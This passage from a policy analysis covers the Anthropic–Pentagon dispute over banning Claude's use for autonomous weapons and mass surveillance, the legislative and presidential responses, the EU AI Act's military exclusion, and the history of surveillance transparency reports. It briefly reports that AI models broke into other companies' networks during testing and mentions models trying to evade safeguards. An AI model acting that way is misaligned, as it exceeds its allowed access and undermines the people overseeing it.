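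## Whether suppliers, the military or legislatures should set the limits

Judges have ruled on what the Pentagon may do to a supplier that refuses its terms without having to decide who should set the limits on military AI. Anthropic and its supporters think a supplier may refuse uses that its product can't handle safely or that the law has not caught up with. The Pentagon and the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) want elected leaders and commanders to decide. The Brennan Center for Justice and the Center for American Progress want Congress to write rules. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute and Sophia Goodfriend of the University of Cambridge doubt that the companies' published red lines restrain much.

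### The supplier's right to refuse

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives different reasons for the company's two bans. He writes that current models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. He argues that the law on surveillance has not caught up with AI's ability to turn purchased records into a full picture of anyone's life.

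A supplier plausibly knows more than its customer about how reliable its model is, because it trained the model and has seen it fail. It has less of an advantage in setting limits on surveillance. Claude might search purchased records very well, but knowing how a model works does not make someone a better judge of how much privacy citizens should have.

Amodei argues that a private company can choose what to sell and the government can buy from someone else. In a television interview on 27 February, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he said Anthropic accepted 98 or 99 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted to do.

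The free speech group FIRE went further in a brief it filed jointly with the EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute and others. FIRE (2026) argued that Claude's safeguards express its makers' values and their judgements about product safety, so the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to change its point of view. If that is right, Anthropic, like a publisher, needs no special expertise to refuse.

Suppliers with worse reasons are also free to refuse military uses of their models. Suppose the owner of an AI company opposed defending Taiwan and barred the military from using its models to do so. Many people who admire Anthropic's bans would want the Pentagon to drop that supplier at once. A right to refuse protects both companies, so we can't use it to judge which of their limits are good.

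### The Pentagon's objection to a veto

O'Neill (2026) argued in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that a company cannot sell itself as indispensable to American power and then decide when the country may use its technology in its own defence. She did not want operational control to rest with "a private permission structure". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

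This is a serious argument about accountability, because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. AFPI also worries about dependence. Thayer argued that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

The word "veto" exaggerates Anthropic's power. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic denied ever seeking an approval role, and it could neither see nor block what the military did with a deployed model. But a commander who respects contracts still has to obey a ban the company wrote, even if the company would never learn of a breach. The ban therefore limits operations, and the Pentagon is entitled to care about that.

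A better reply is that the public can hold officials, including the president, accountable only for what it can find out, and the Pentagon keeps most of its AI contracts and uses of AI secret.

The Pentagon's approach may also increase its dependence on suppliers. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade associations warned that technology companies would reconsider government work if an agency could respond to a dispute over commercial terms with a security designation. One of the four, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, repeated the concern in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), after the Pentagon won in that court. The associations' members sell to the government and want favourable terms, but if some did leave, the military would depend more on the rest.

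### The comparison with arms makers

The interviewer asked Amodei why Anthropic should tell the military what to do with its AI, when Boeing sets no such rules for the aircraft it builds for the military. Amodei replied that generals understand aircraft, whereas AI is new and changes too fast. This is not a very good answer, because aerospace companies innovate too, as the interviewer pointed out, and a customer's unfamiliarity with a product is mainly a reason to explain it.

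The flyingpenguin blog post *DisInfo 101*, a furious attack on the interview, makes a stronger case. Military aircraft come with thousands of pages of technical orders, which set the range of speeds, heights and loads the aircraft can safely handle and specify how it may carry weapons. Boeing also stations representatives at military bases.

The blogger overstates the point by treating all this as Boeing giving orders. The manufacturer supplies much of the information in the US Air Force's technical orders, but the Air Force makes it binding by issuing the orders under its own authority. A pilot may depart from them in an emergency.

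The comparison therefore supports only part of Anthropic's position. Warning the military that Claude cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian is much like stating a maximum speed. Forbidding the military to analyse purchased records is more like telling an air force which country not to bomb, and arms makers do not normally do that.

Even on weapons, Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use, although it could have warned the Pentagon and disclaimed responsibility instead. It had a reason, since a weapon that misidentifies its target may kill civilians who never agreed to the risk.

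Comparing AI companies to aircraft manufacturers is also unfair to the AI companies in one respect. Nobody calls it a veto when a manufacturer builds only cargo planes and not bombers. Anthropic sells a general model that can summarise repair reports or help pick targets. It can decline the second job only by training the model to refuse or by banning that use in the contract, so an ordinary business decision looks like interference. However, the Pentagon only licenses Claude, whereas an air force that buys a cargo plane can turn it into a gunship, as the United States did with the C-130.

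### The case for leaving it to Congress

Toh and Ayoub of the Brennan Center distrust both the companies and the Pentagon. They found that industry leaders have a growing role in policy on buying, testing and overseeing the technology they profit from. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has sharply cut its own work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. It may also lack the data to check many AI systems properly because they are proprietary.

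In October, Allison McManus urged Congress to put robust safeguards into the annual defence policy bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, Center for American Progress).

A statute has a large practical advantage over a contract because it can cover every supplier. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the work went to its competitors. If Congress had banned the same uses, the ban would have applied to those competitors too. Lawmakers would also have passed the ban in public, and voters could have removed them for it, which answers much of AFPI's objection to private limits.

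The main doubt about setting limits by law is whether the law would restrain the military. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, the arms control analyst Michael Klare called the exceptions in two recent bills very strict, but conceded that the Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress" if determined to. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict would rather make Congress vote to allow a dangerous system than let the president waive a ban. That would give lawmakers more control, but an urgent request would have to wait for a vote. Enforcing a statute would also require detecting violations, and secrecy makes that as difficult as it is with a contract.

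Amodei agrees that Congress should decide, but says it moves too slowly and that Anthropic must "draw a line in the sand" in the meantime. The interviewer pointed out that if AI keeps advancing at its current pace, Congress may never catch up, in which case the company's temporary role would become permanent. Amodei answered that "there's only catching up once", because only two uses are at issue. That seems optimistic, since a more capable model could easily make a third use contentious.

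His complaint about speed was fair in February, but by the summer Congress had begun to act. Just Security described bills from five senators as among Congress's first serious efforts to set safeguards for military AI.

### Red lines as publicity

Goodfriend told The Intercept that the companies' contracts showed engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance, targeting and killing. Her doubts therefore go beyond the contracts' mention of autonomous systems.

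Khlaaf is more concerned about who defines the dangers. She thinks the companies have offered little evidence for their risk forecasts and favour risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race or a threat to human existence. She pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own disclosures that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, and questioned whether such companies should help design safeguards at all. She called letting them judge risks with "life-or-death consequences" a "subversion of democratic processes".

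These criticisms can apply even to a company that keeps to all its red lines, because it can still help to build weapons. Toh and Ayoub give an example from January 2026, when two Pentagon bodies launched a $100 million contest for technology to direct swarms of drones. One successful entry, led by the software company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to translate commanders' spoken orders into machine-readable instructions. Many people who had read OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons would be surprised to find its model in a drone swarm, although OpenAI could reasonably say that translating an order is not directing a weapon.

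The best evidence against the critics is that Anthropic kept its bans even though this put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. A company that cared only about its image might have found a quieter way to resolve the conflict.

But the refusal was also good publicity. The flyingpenguin blogger, who admires Anthropic, called the Pentagon's designation the most valuable brand positioning any AI company had ever received. FIRE quotes a memorandum in which the Pentagon's Under Secretary Emil Michael accused Anthropic of "brand-building".

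Anthropic's contract terms matter more than its motives, because a ban adopted for publicity binds the customer just as firmly once signed. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company's signed agreement reflects its public red lines, but the clauses OpenAI has published are narrower than those red lines. Google's reported wording is weaker still. The critics' case is therefore stronger against OpenAI and Google than against Anthropic.

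### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*, the Pentagon held that the contract did not need to mention mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, because federal law already prevents the first and internal policy already restricts the second.

Toh and Ayoub partly agree with the Pentagon about surveillance law. They think collecting and analyzing Americans' sensitive data on a large scale conflicts with the Fourth Amendment. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency bought phone location data without a warrant. Either the Pentagon does not count this as mass surveillance, or the law prevents less than the Pentagon claims. A court could settle whether such purchases are legal.

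The claim about weapons is easier to check. Directive 3000.09 does restrict them, though less than Anthropic's ban would. The directive dates from 2012 and the Pentagon last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It has lasted through several changes of president, which supports the Pentagon's case, but the department can still rewrite it alone.

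Testing could show whether a model is reliable enough for a given weapon. Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to develop prototypes with the Pentagon in a "sandbox", a closed test environment, but that the Pentagon wanted to do whatever it liked from the start. He doubted the reliability of the models of February 2026, and a newer model might pass tests that those would have failed. The results would be more convincing if neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon ran the tests.

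Amodei also said that, as far as Anthropic knew, nobody in the military had run into either ban. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, so it would probably have heard of a problem only if someone complained. If he was right, the bans had caused the military almost no difficulty, but had also not prevented anything.

No test or court ruling would settle who should decide when Congress has not acted, and people who agree on every fact about data brokers and language models could still disagree about it. The Pentagon treats the absence of a law as leaving the choice to its own officials, while Amodei thinks the gap shows only that lawmakers have not kept up.

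They could also disagree about how far to trust the military. Michael told CBS News that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing". He said the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing, but would never promise a company not to defend the country. Anthropic replied that the offer came with "legalese" that would have let the Pentagon ignore the limits. The military's record can help people decide how far to trust it, but people who accept the same record may still want different outside checks.

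### Where the opponents agree

Anthropic and the Pentagon are closer on weapons than the phrase "red line" suggests. The Pentagon said it was not interested in using Claude for either of the purposes Anthropic feared. Amodei does not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle, and thinks the United States may eventually need them because its adversaries will have them. Much of the disagreement is about when such weapons will be ready and who decides that.

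Support for human control also crosses party lines. The advocacy group ARI (2026) cited Vice President JD Vance's calls for humans to make life-and-death decisions when it asked Congress to give service members the final say over lethal autonomous weapons. Senator Slotkin's office said in *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) that some command decisions are too consequential for machines. This general agreement does not settle how carefully an officer must consider each target.

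Both sides also accept that a company and the government need not do business with each other. Anthropic wrote in its brief that if it and the Pentagon cannot agree, "then they should not work together". Thayer accepts that a company may turn down government work, which is hard to reconcile with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank supporting Anthropic, granted in its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that Congress had given the Pentagon substantial power over supply chain risks.

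Amodei said it was untenable in the long term for a company and the Pentagon to argue over these questions by themselves, and he wants Congress to act. AFPI's complaint about private companies would not apply to a law passed by Congress. AFPI might still oppose a law that regulated military operations, because it wants decisions about the conduct of war to stay with officials who answer to the president as well as the public.

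## Government rules written in response

Within months of Anthropic's refusal, which concerned only its own contract, officials and lawmakers were writing rules for all suppliers. A contract term can influence such rules in several ways. Lawmakers may copy the term into a statute, so that the military must follow it whichever model it uses. The government, as the buyer, may instead forbid its suppliers from asking for such a term. Opponents of a new law may also argue that contracts and existing policies already deal with the problem.

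In 2026 the White House and the Pentagon forbade restrictions like Anthropic's, while several senators tried to write versions of them into law.

### Forbidding suppliers to set limits

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January order to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts applied only to the Pentagon. On 5 June President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a six-page directive that also covers the intelligence agencies. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that agencies must end a contract "for default or for convenience" if the supplier tries to limit what they do with its AI. Agencies can get strictly limited waivers for pressing needs.

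The two kinds of termination have very different consequences under an ordinary contract. When the government terminates for convenience, it no longer wants the work and normally pays for what the supplier has done so far. When it terminates for default, it says the supplier has failed to perform. The supplier may then have to cover the extra cost of a replacement, and other agencies can hold the default against it.

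A supplier that reminds the Pentagon of a ban on mass surveillance in their signed contract has not failed to perform, because the Pentagon accepted that term. A termination for default would therefore be hard to defend in court, while a termination for convenience would be much easier to defend. A supplier that stopped work over a use its contract allowed would be in a weaker position and could well be terminated for default. Under an other transaction agreement, the consequences depend on the terms the parties wrote.

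The memorandum lets officials drop a supplier less dramatically than by calling it a security threat. Judge Rita Lin's orders in Anthropic's favour still allowed the government to stop using the company's products by lawful means. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, told Freedberg that the memorandum probably came too late to affect the pending lawsuits but could give the administration a "do-over". Other experts disagreed about its effect on the cases.

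The order's effect on restrictions the Pentagon has already accepted is less clear. OpenAI's March contract language forbids domestic surveillance of Americans. Read literally, this is a company restricting how the government uses its AI. The Pentagon could answer that the language only reflects existing law and so restricts nothing. That would let OpenAI keep its clause, but no supplier could then ban a legal use, which is what Anthropic wanted to do.

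Freedberg describes the waiver as leaving room for the National Security Agency's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model. Suppliers therefore still have bargaining power, since an agency that badly needs a model may be able to keep using it even if the developer insists on limits.

In the same memorandum, the president told agencies to reject suppliers' rules and revoked Biden-era guardrails on national security AI that the administration considered too restrictive. The revocation weakens the "any lawful use" standard, which restrains an agency only as far as the government's own rules do.

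Trump also gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their buying processes for the "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, includes this wording. An agency with several suppliers can manage without one of them, so the instruction makes threats to terminate a contract more credible.

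Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the fast review fits with slower work Congress had already ordered. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A targeting model used by 300 specialists would fall outside that requirement, although its mistakes could be far more serious than those of a widely used writing assistant.

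For civilian agencies, the nearest equivalent is the AI clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) drafted in March 2026 for its schedules of pre-negotiated contracts. The clause, which is not binding until GSA adds it to those contracts, would let agencies use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose. For example, if the law allowed it, a benefits office could use a model to decide claims without the human review that Anthropic's public policy requires.

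In December 2025, the president's budget office issued milder procurement guidance. It told agencies that buy large language models to ask suppliers for their acceptable use policies and other documents about the model. Six months later, the president told national security agencies to end contracts with companies that tried to impose such policies.

### Senate bills that would set limits by law

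Senators started drafting legislation less than two weeks after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. On 11 March, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Senator Adam Schiff was writing a bill on AI in warfare and surveillance and was considering using the annual defence bill to pass it.

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. Its three bans on military AI use cover killing with autonomous weapons, spying on Americans and launching nuclear weapons. According to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), the Pentagon could not use autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization". Responsible Statecraft quotes looser wording, which would bar such use "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

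Most people would take "human authorization" to mean that a person approves each killing. "Appropriate levels of human judgment", already the standard in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, is looser. A commander might meet it by choosing an area and a type of target, then leaving the weapon to find the targets. Slotkin's bill would still turn a departmental policy into a law that the Pentagon could not rewrite alone.

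Her surveillance ban covers spying on "individuals or groups in the United States" without a legal reason. This would protect a foreign student on a temporary visa, whom OpenAI's March language may leave out. But "a legal reason" raises the same question as "any lawful use". If buying phone location records is legal, a command might say it has a legal reason.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, is much harder to get around. As introduced, it would bar the Pentagon from using AI to "query, correlate, analyze, or disseminate information" about a US person in the country for any of six purposes, including tracking the person, mapping their contacts and matching an identity across datasets.

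This wording almost exactly fits the earlier example of an analyst searching purchased phone records for people who visited a mosque and later passed near an army base. A Pentagon lawyer might argue that a single search of old records is not "surveillance", but would struggle to deny that it is a query. Gillibrand's text also prohibits using AI "solely on the basis of activity protected by the First Amendment", which includes going to a mosque.

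The command could try to rely on an exception that allows the use of AI to protect personnel and bases from a "specific, credible, and articulable threat". The exception might cover the search if the command had a tip about a planned attack on the base, but it would not if the command just wanted a general idea of who was nearby.

The bill has at least one drafting problem. An exception for activity "expressly authorized by Federal law" appears inside the last of the six purposes, on selecting people for investigation, and lawyers could argue over whether it also applies to the other five. The bill also would not protect a student on a temporary visa, because it uses the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act's definition of a US person.

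On weapons, Gillibrand would forbid the Pentagon to "develop, procure, field, or employ" autonomous systems, except for non-lethal systems and certain defences against incoming attacks, such as a supervised weapon that shoots down drones approaching a base. The supervised weapons could engage objects but not people. The ban goes further than anything Anthropic asked for, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle.

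The bill would also create some of the records that outsiders now lack. The Pentagon would have to log its high-consequence uses of AI in enough detail for a later investigation. It would normally have to notify the two armed services committees 15 days before first deploying AI for a new category of such uses, and identify the people accountable for the decisions. The committees could then question an official before the deployment.

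Another provision would require AI suppliers to report security incidents and worrying model behaviour to the Pentagon, some within 72 hours. The Pentagon would have to add this clause to existing contracts as well as new ones. A company would have to tell its customer if a model tried to evade its safeguards, but the list of incidents does not specifically include the customer using the model for something the contract forbids.

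Gillibrand had no co-sponsors when she announced the bill. Her office told Defense One that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill (*New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*, 2026).

Schiff introduced his own bill on 8 June. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, also published by the U.S. Senate, would permit autonomous weapons but make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. That officer "shall exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". A drone that lost contact with its operator could not pick and attack a target that an authorised person had not already selected. Testers could check this by jamming the drone's radio, but no test can measure an "appropriate" level of judgement.

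Schiff's bill also requires weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so the department could not weaken the requirement by rewriting the principles. The clauses OpenAI published contain no comparable phrase for most of the rules they cite.

Any of these bills would also change what existing contracts allow. An agreement to allow "any lawful use" covers only uses that are legal at the time. If Congress banned the location search, the search would fall outside xAI's contract as well as OpenAI's, and neither company would have to renegotiate.

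### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year since 1961, so lawmakers often attach proposals to it that would struggle to pass alone. Slotkin told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*) that she expected the Senate Armed Services Committee to include her bill in its starting draft of the NDAA, and she took this as a sign that both parties agreed on the bill.

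The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the AI provisions mostly followed a bill that Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier. The Republican majority accepted the text. The provisions also drew on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly wanted to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force.

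The committee's text would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Weapons would have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Neither phrase requires a person to approve each strike. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous systems.

The committee did add detail that the directive lacks. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. Each system would need a fail-safe manual override and would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, an investigator could use such records to see whether a model had proposed the target and on what basis.

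The text would also write the directive's existing review process for autonomous weapons into law. OpenAI's weapons clause is only as strict as the law and the Pentagon's own policy. If the review process were law, the Pentagon would need Congress to remove it.

The weapons would still need testing, and the committee gave much of that job to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

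The committee's protections against domestic surveillance were weaker than its limits on weapons, and the Arms Control Association found them less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. One likely reason for the gap between surveillance and weapons is that the Pentagon already had a weapons directive that both parties could copy into law. A firm rule on purchased records would have taken away a power the military wanted to keep, judging by reports of its talks with Anthropic.

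The House Armed Services Committee took a different approach to weapons. Its version would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That includes planning operations, developing targets and matching weapons to them. In the subcommittee draft, the provision was titled "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems".

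Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". Unlike a ban on fully autonomous weapons, the House provision would cover a model that proposes targets for officers to approve, as Claude did in the war with Iran. But the Pentagon would write the new guidelines, so they could be stricter or looser than lawmakers expect.

Congress has at least made it harder for the Pentagon to weaken the directive unnoticed. Basumallik and colleagues list three earlier requirements. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive and give its reasons in unclassified form.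 None of these laws prevents a change or waiver, but the committees can ask about one soon after it happens.

The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. Negotiators then wrote a compromise based on that bill and the Senate committee's draft. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise on 8 December, and the House Rules Committee posted it as the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

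The compromise was not yet law. Marcia Smith (2026) wrote that evening in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Rules Committee planned to meet on the bill the next day. The Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a stopgap measure to fund the government after that Friday.

The compromise runs to 4,110 pages. Its titles on procurement and research include plans for drone units, autonomy requirements for unmanned vessels and a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. No section heading in those titles indicates a general limit on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Senate's framework or the House's instruction may still have survived in another title, since the House had numbered its AI provisions among the sections of Title XV. A rule on surveillance could also be in the yearly intelligence authorisation act, which the compromise includes.

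The fate of the provisions on suppliers is just as uncertain. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists frameworks for supply chain risk and bans on certain sources among the reforms that lawmakers were advancing in July. Congress has passed similar bans before, effectively barring the government from using Huawei and ZTE in the 2019 act and banning certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's, in the 2026 act. But a ban on foreign suppliers would not help an American company in Anthropic's position. Helping such a company would require changing the supply chain laws themselves, for example by defining "manipulate" to exclude openly enforcing a contract.

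The table follows the two limits that Anthropic refused to drop.

| Text | Lethal autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms | Forbidden | Forbidden if it is "mass" surveillance |
| Slotkin's bill, March | No killing without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | Forbidden without a legal reason |
| Gillibrand's bill, 2 June | Forbidden, except for some defensive systems | AI tracking and profiling of US persons in the country forbidden, with exceptions |
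| Presidential memorandum, 5 June | Suppliers may not impose a limit, unless an agency gets a waiver | The same |
| Senate committee's defence bill, June | Allowed, with human judgement, technical controls and records | Some protection, but less specific than in the other Democratic senators' bills |
| House committee's defence bill | Pentagon must extend its own rules to AI that helps choose targets | Outside the scope of that provision |
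| Compromise defence bill, 8 December | Survival of either chamber's provision unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The Senate committee's text would not enact either of Anthropic's two bans, even if it became law in full. It replaces the ban on lethal autonomous warfare with conditions for using lethal autonomous weapons, and it omits most of the detail in the ban on mass surveillance. The committee's only categorical prohibition covers the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which Anthropic and the Pentagon had not disputed.

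### Existing rules as an argument against new ones

There is less evidence that private terms have weakened the case for legislation. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that when Anthropic raised its concerns, the Pentagon replied that its guidelines already prohibited mass surveillance with AI. Anyone who accepts that reply has little reason to want a new law. A published contract could be used in the same way. A senator who did not want to vote on surveillance could cite OpenAI's March amendment and say that the company had already dealt with the problem.

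OpenAI's amendment did not stop the first bills. The company published the new language on 2 March, Axios reported on Schiff's drafting nine days later, and Slotkin introduced her bill the following week. The contracts may still have made some lawmakers less willing to fight for a strict surveillance rule in June, but nothing public shows that the committee considered the contracts. Such influence is hard to detect because lawmakers rarely explain why they decided not to propose something.

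### Which measures responded to Anthropic

Rules issued after the dispute may not have been responses to it. The June memorandum has the strongest connection, though it names no company. Mike Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, told Freedberg that its passages on working with companies "clearly" reflected the dispute. Shanahan saw "no other interpretation". The memorandum's terms support this reading because they penalise what the Pentagon accused Anthropic of doing.

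There is also fairly good evidence that Slotkin's and Schiff's bills responded to the standoff, though reporters made the connection more explicitly than the senators did. BGR describes Slotkin's bill as partly a response to the standoff. Axios wrote that the issue Schiff was working on was "at the heart of" it, while Schiff himself spoke more generally of an "urgent need for guardrails" on the Pentagon's use of AI.

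The Pentagon's heavy use of AI for planning strikes on Iran may also explain the House provision on targeting. Clark linked the two, and that use would have worried lawmakers even if Anthropic had signed. The idea of a nuclear ban like the Senate committee's dates to at least 2023, when members of both parties sought one. The White House guidance of December 2025 and the defence act for fiscal 2026 came before the dispute became public.

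Congress had been asking for more information about Directive 3000.09 for several years, so some of the fiscal 2027 provisions would probably have appeared without the dispute. The dispute seems to have mattered more for surveillance, where Anthropic's refusal drew attention to purchased data and the committee ended up with the weaker text.

### The European Union's military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act is the most comprehensive AI law of any large jurisdiction, but it does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a public body or a private company. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, which helps explain the exclusion.

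A company that sells a general chatbot in Europe has to follow the Act for its civilian business. The Act does not cover a defence ministry's use of the same chatbot to sort intelligence. It would cover a police force's use of the chatbot to help investigate a burglary, even if the force had bought the system from a military supplier.

National law, human rights law and the laws of war still apply to European armed forces, but none of them was written for language models. The AI Act requires human oversight, record-keeping and testing, but it does not cover military use. A European ministry that wants those protections in a military system therefore has to put them in the contract, and a supplier that wants a usage limit has to do the same. This makes European contracts more important on these points than they would be if the Act covered military use, and the public has the same difficulty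 finding out what they contain.

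## Public records of surveillance technology and what they changed

The oldest of the Pentagon's AI agreements dates from 2025, so the long-term effects of publishing them are not yet known. Surveillance technology has a longer history of disclosure. Company reports, police contracts, leaked files and city records have all exposed government surveillance, and new rules followed in each case. Leaks, lawsuits and elections usually added to the pressure for those rules, so it is hard to tell how much the documents themselves contributed.

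### Company reports on government data demands

In April 2010 Google began publishing how often governments asked it to hand over users' data or remove content. Google (2010) said it believed that "greater transparency will lead to less censorship". China's conduct was an important reason for publishing the figures, according to *Case Study #3*, a history of these reports by the US think tank New America. Google also wanted Congress to reform the law on when police could demand data from online services.

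Few companies followed at first. *Mixed traditions* (Ballard and Parsons, 2022) cites a count of two technology companies publishing such reports in 2012 and 71 in 2020. New America attributes the growth mainly to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about the NSA, which damaged customers' trust in American technology companies.

Customers now wanted to know about national security demands, which companies could barely mention. The FBI uses national security letters to get records such as subscriber and billing details. Orders under FISA, the foreign intelligence law, can also cover the content of messages. From the summer of 2013, the government let companies disclose some combined totals for these demands, in bands of 1,000. The Ninth Circuit's *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023) therefore slightly overstates the secrecy when it says the government treated all such figures as classified until 2014.

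Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn asked the surveillance court for permission to publish more about the demands they received. They dropped their cases in January 2014 in return for new reporting terms, which the Justice Department's *Notice* (2014) sets out. A company could report each kind of demand in bands of 1,000, or all of them together in bands of 250. It had to wait six months to publish FISA figures, and two years to include an order that was the first of its kind for a product. The longer delay stops readers from working out that the government has just gained access to, for example, a new messaging app.

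The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 wrote these terms into law and added narrower bands. The Ninth Circuit gives an example of what a company could publish if it had received one FISA order for content, three for other data and no national security letters.

| Option under the 2015 Act | How often | What the company could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Separate figures in bands of 1,000 | Every six months | 0–999 for each kind of demand |
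| Separate figures in bands of 500 | Every six months | 0–499 for each kind |
| One total in bands of 250 | Every six months | 0–249 |
| One total in bands of 100 | Once a year | 0–99 |

The lowest band in every option starts at zero, so the company could not tell its users that it had received no letters. Even under the narrowest option, its report would look the same as one from a company that had received 99 demands.

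Twitter wanted to publish the exact numbers of national security requests it received in the second half of 2013, including any zeros. It sent the FBI a draft in April 2014, the FBI refused in September, and Twitter sued. In March 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the government. The judges applied a demanding First Amendment test, but after reading classified evidence they accepted that foreign adversaries could use the numbers to learn which services to avoid. Twitter's outside lawyers never saw that evidence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 January 2024 (SCOTUSblog, *X Corp. v. Garland*).

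The reporting rules have therefore lasted. Google still states in its *United States national security requests for user information* that the law limits what it may share. Anthropic publishes a similar report with a section on national security requests. The report covers government demands for users' data, not how governments use Claude.

Parsons (2017), in *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports*, tested telecommunications companies' reports against the model that Fung, Graham and Weil set out in *Full Disclosure*. He found that the reports had changed companies' behaviour but were "largely ineffective in prodding governments to behave more accountably". Canadian companies routinely left out the help they gave to surveillance without being legally required to, so a reader who saw only the number of court orders would not have known about it.

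Many reports also lacked basic detail. Ballard and Parsons scored phone and internet companies in Canada, Britain and the United States, and found that only AT&T, Verizon and Telefónica fully disclosed the types of request, how many they received, how often they complied and how many customers were affected. British law barred companies from publishing figures on interception warrants.

The 2015 Act also ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, a much larger change than the reporting bands. That change was due to Snowden's documents. A company that handed over every customer's call records under one order could have reported it as a single order, which would have hidden the scale from readers. The company reports did contribute to the narrower rule on reporting, because they gave the industry something specific to ask for. But the leak had damaged customers' trust in the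 companies and led the companies to ask for that rule in court.

Government demands for user data have continued to grow, according to The Star's *US government requests for social media user data are soaring* (2026), though companies also have more users than they did in 2010. Some companies told the Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies and rights organizations, that they hear little from outsiders after publishing transparency reports. Advocates replied that they still use the figures in research and lawsuits. In *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies*, Trujillo (2026) explains that subpoenas from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) typically become public only when a user learns of one and challenges it in court, or when a company documents it in a transparency report.

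### Stingrays and the agreements that hid them

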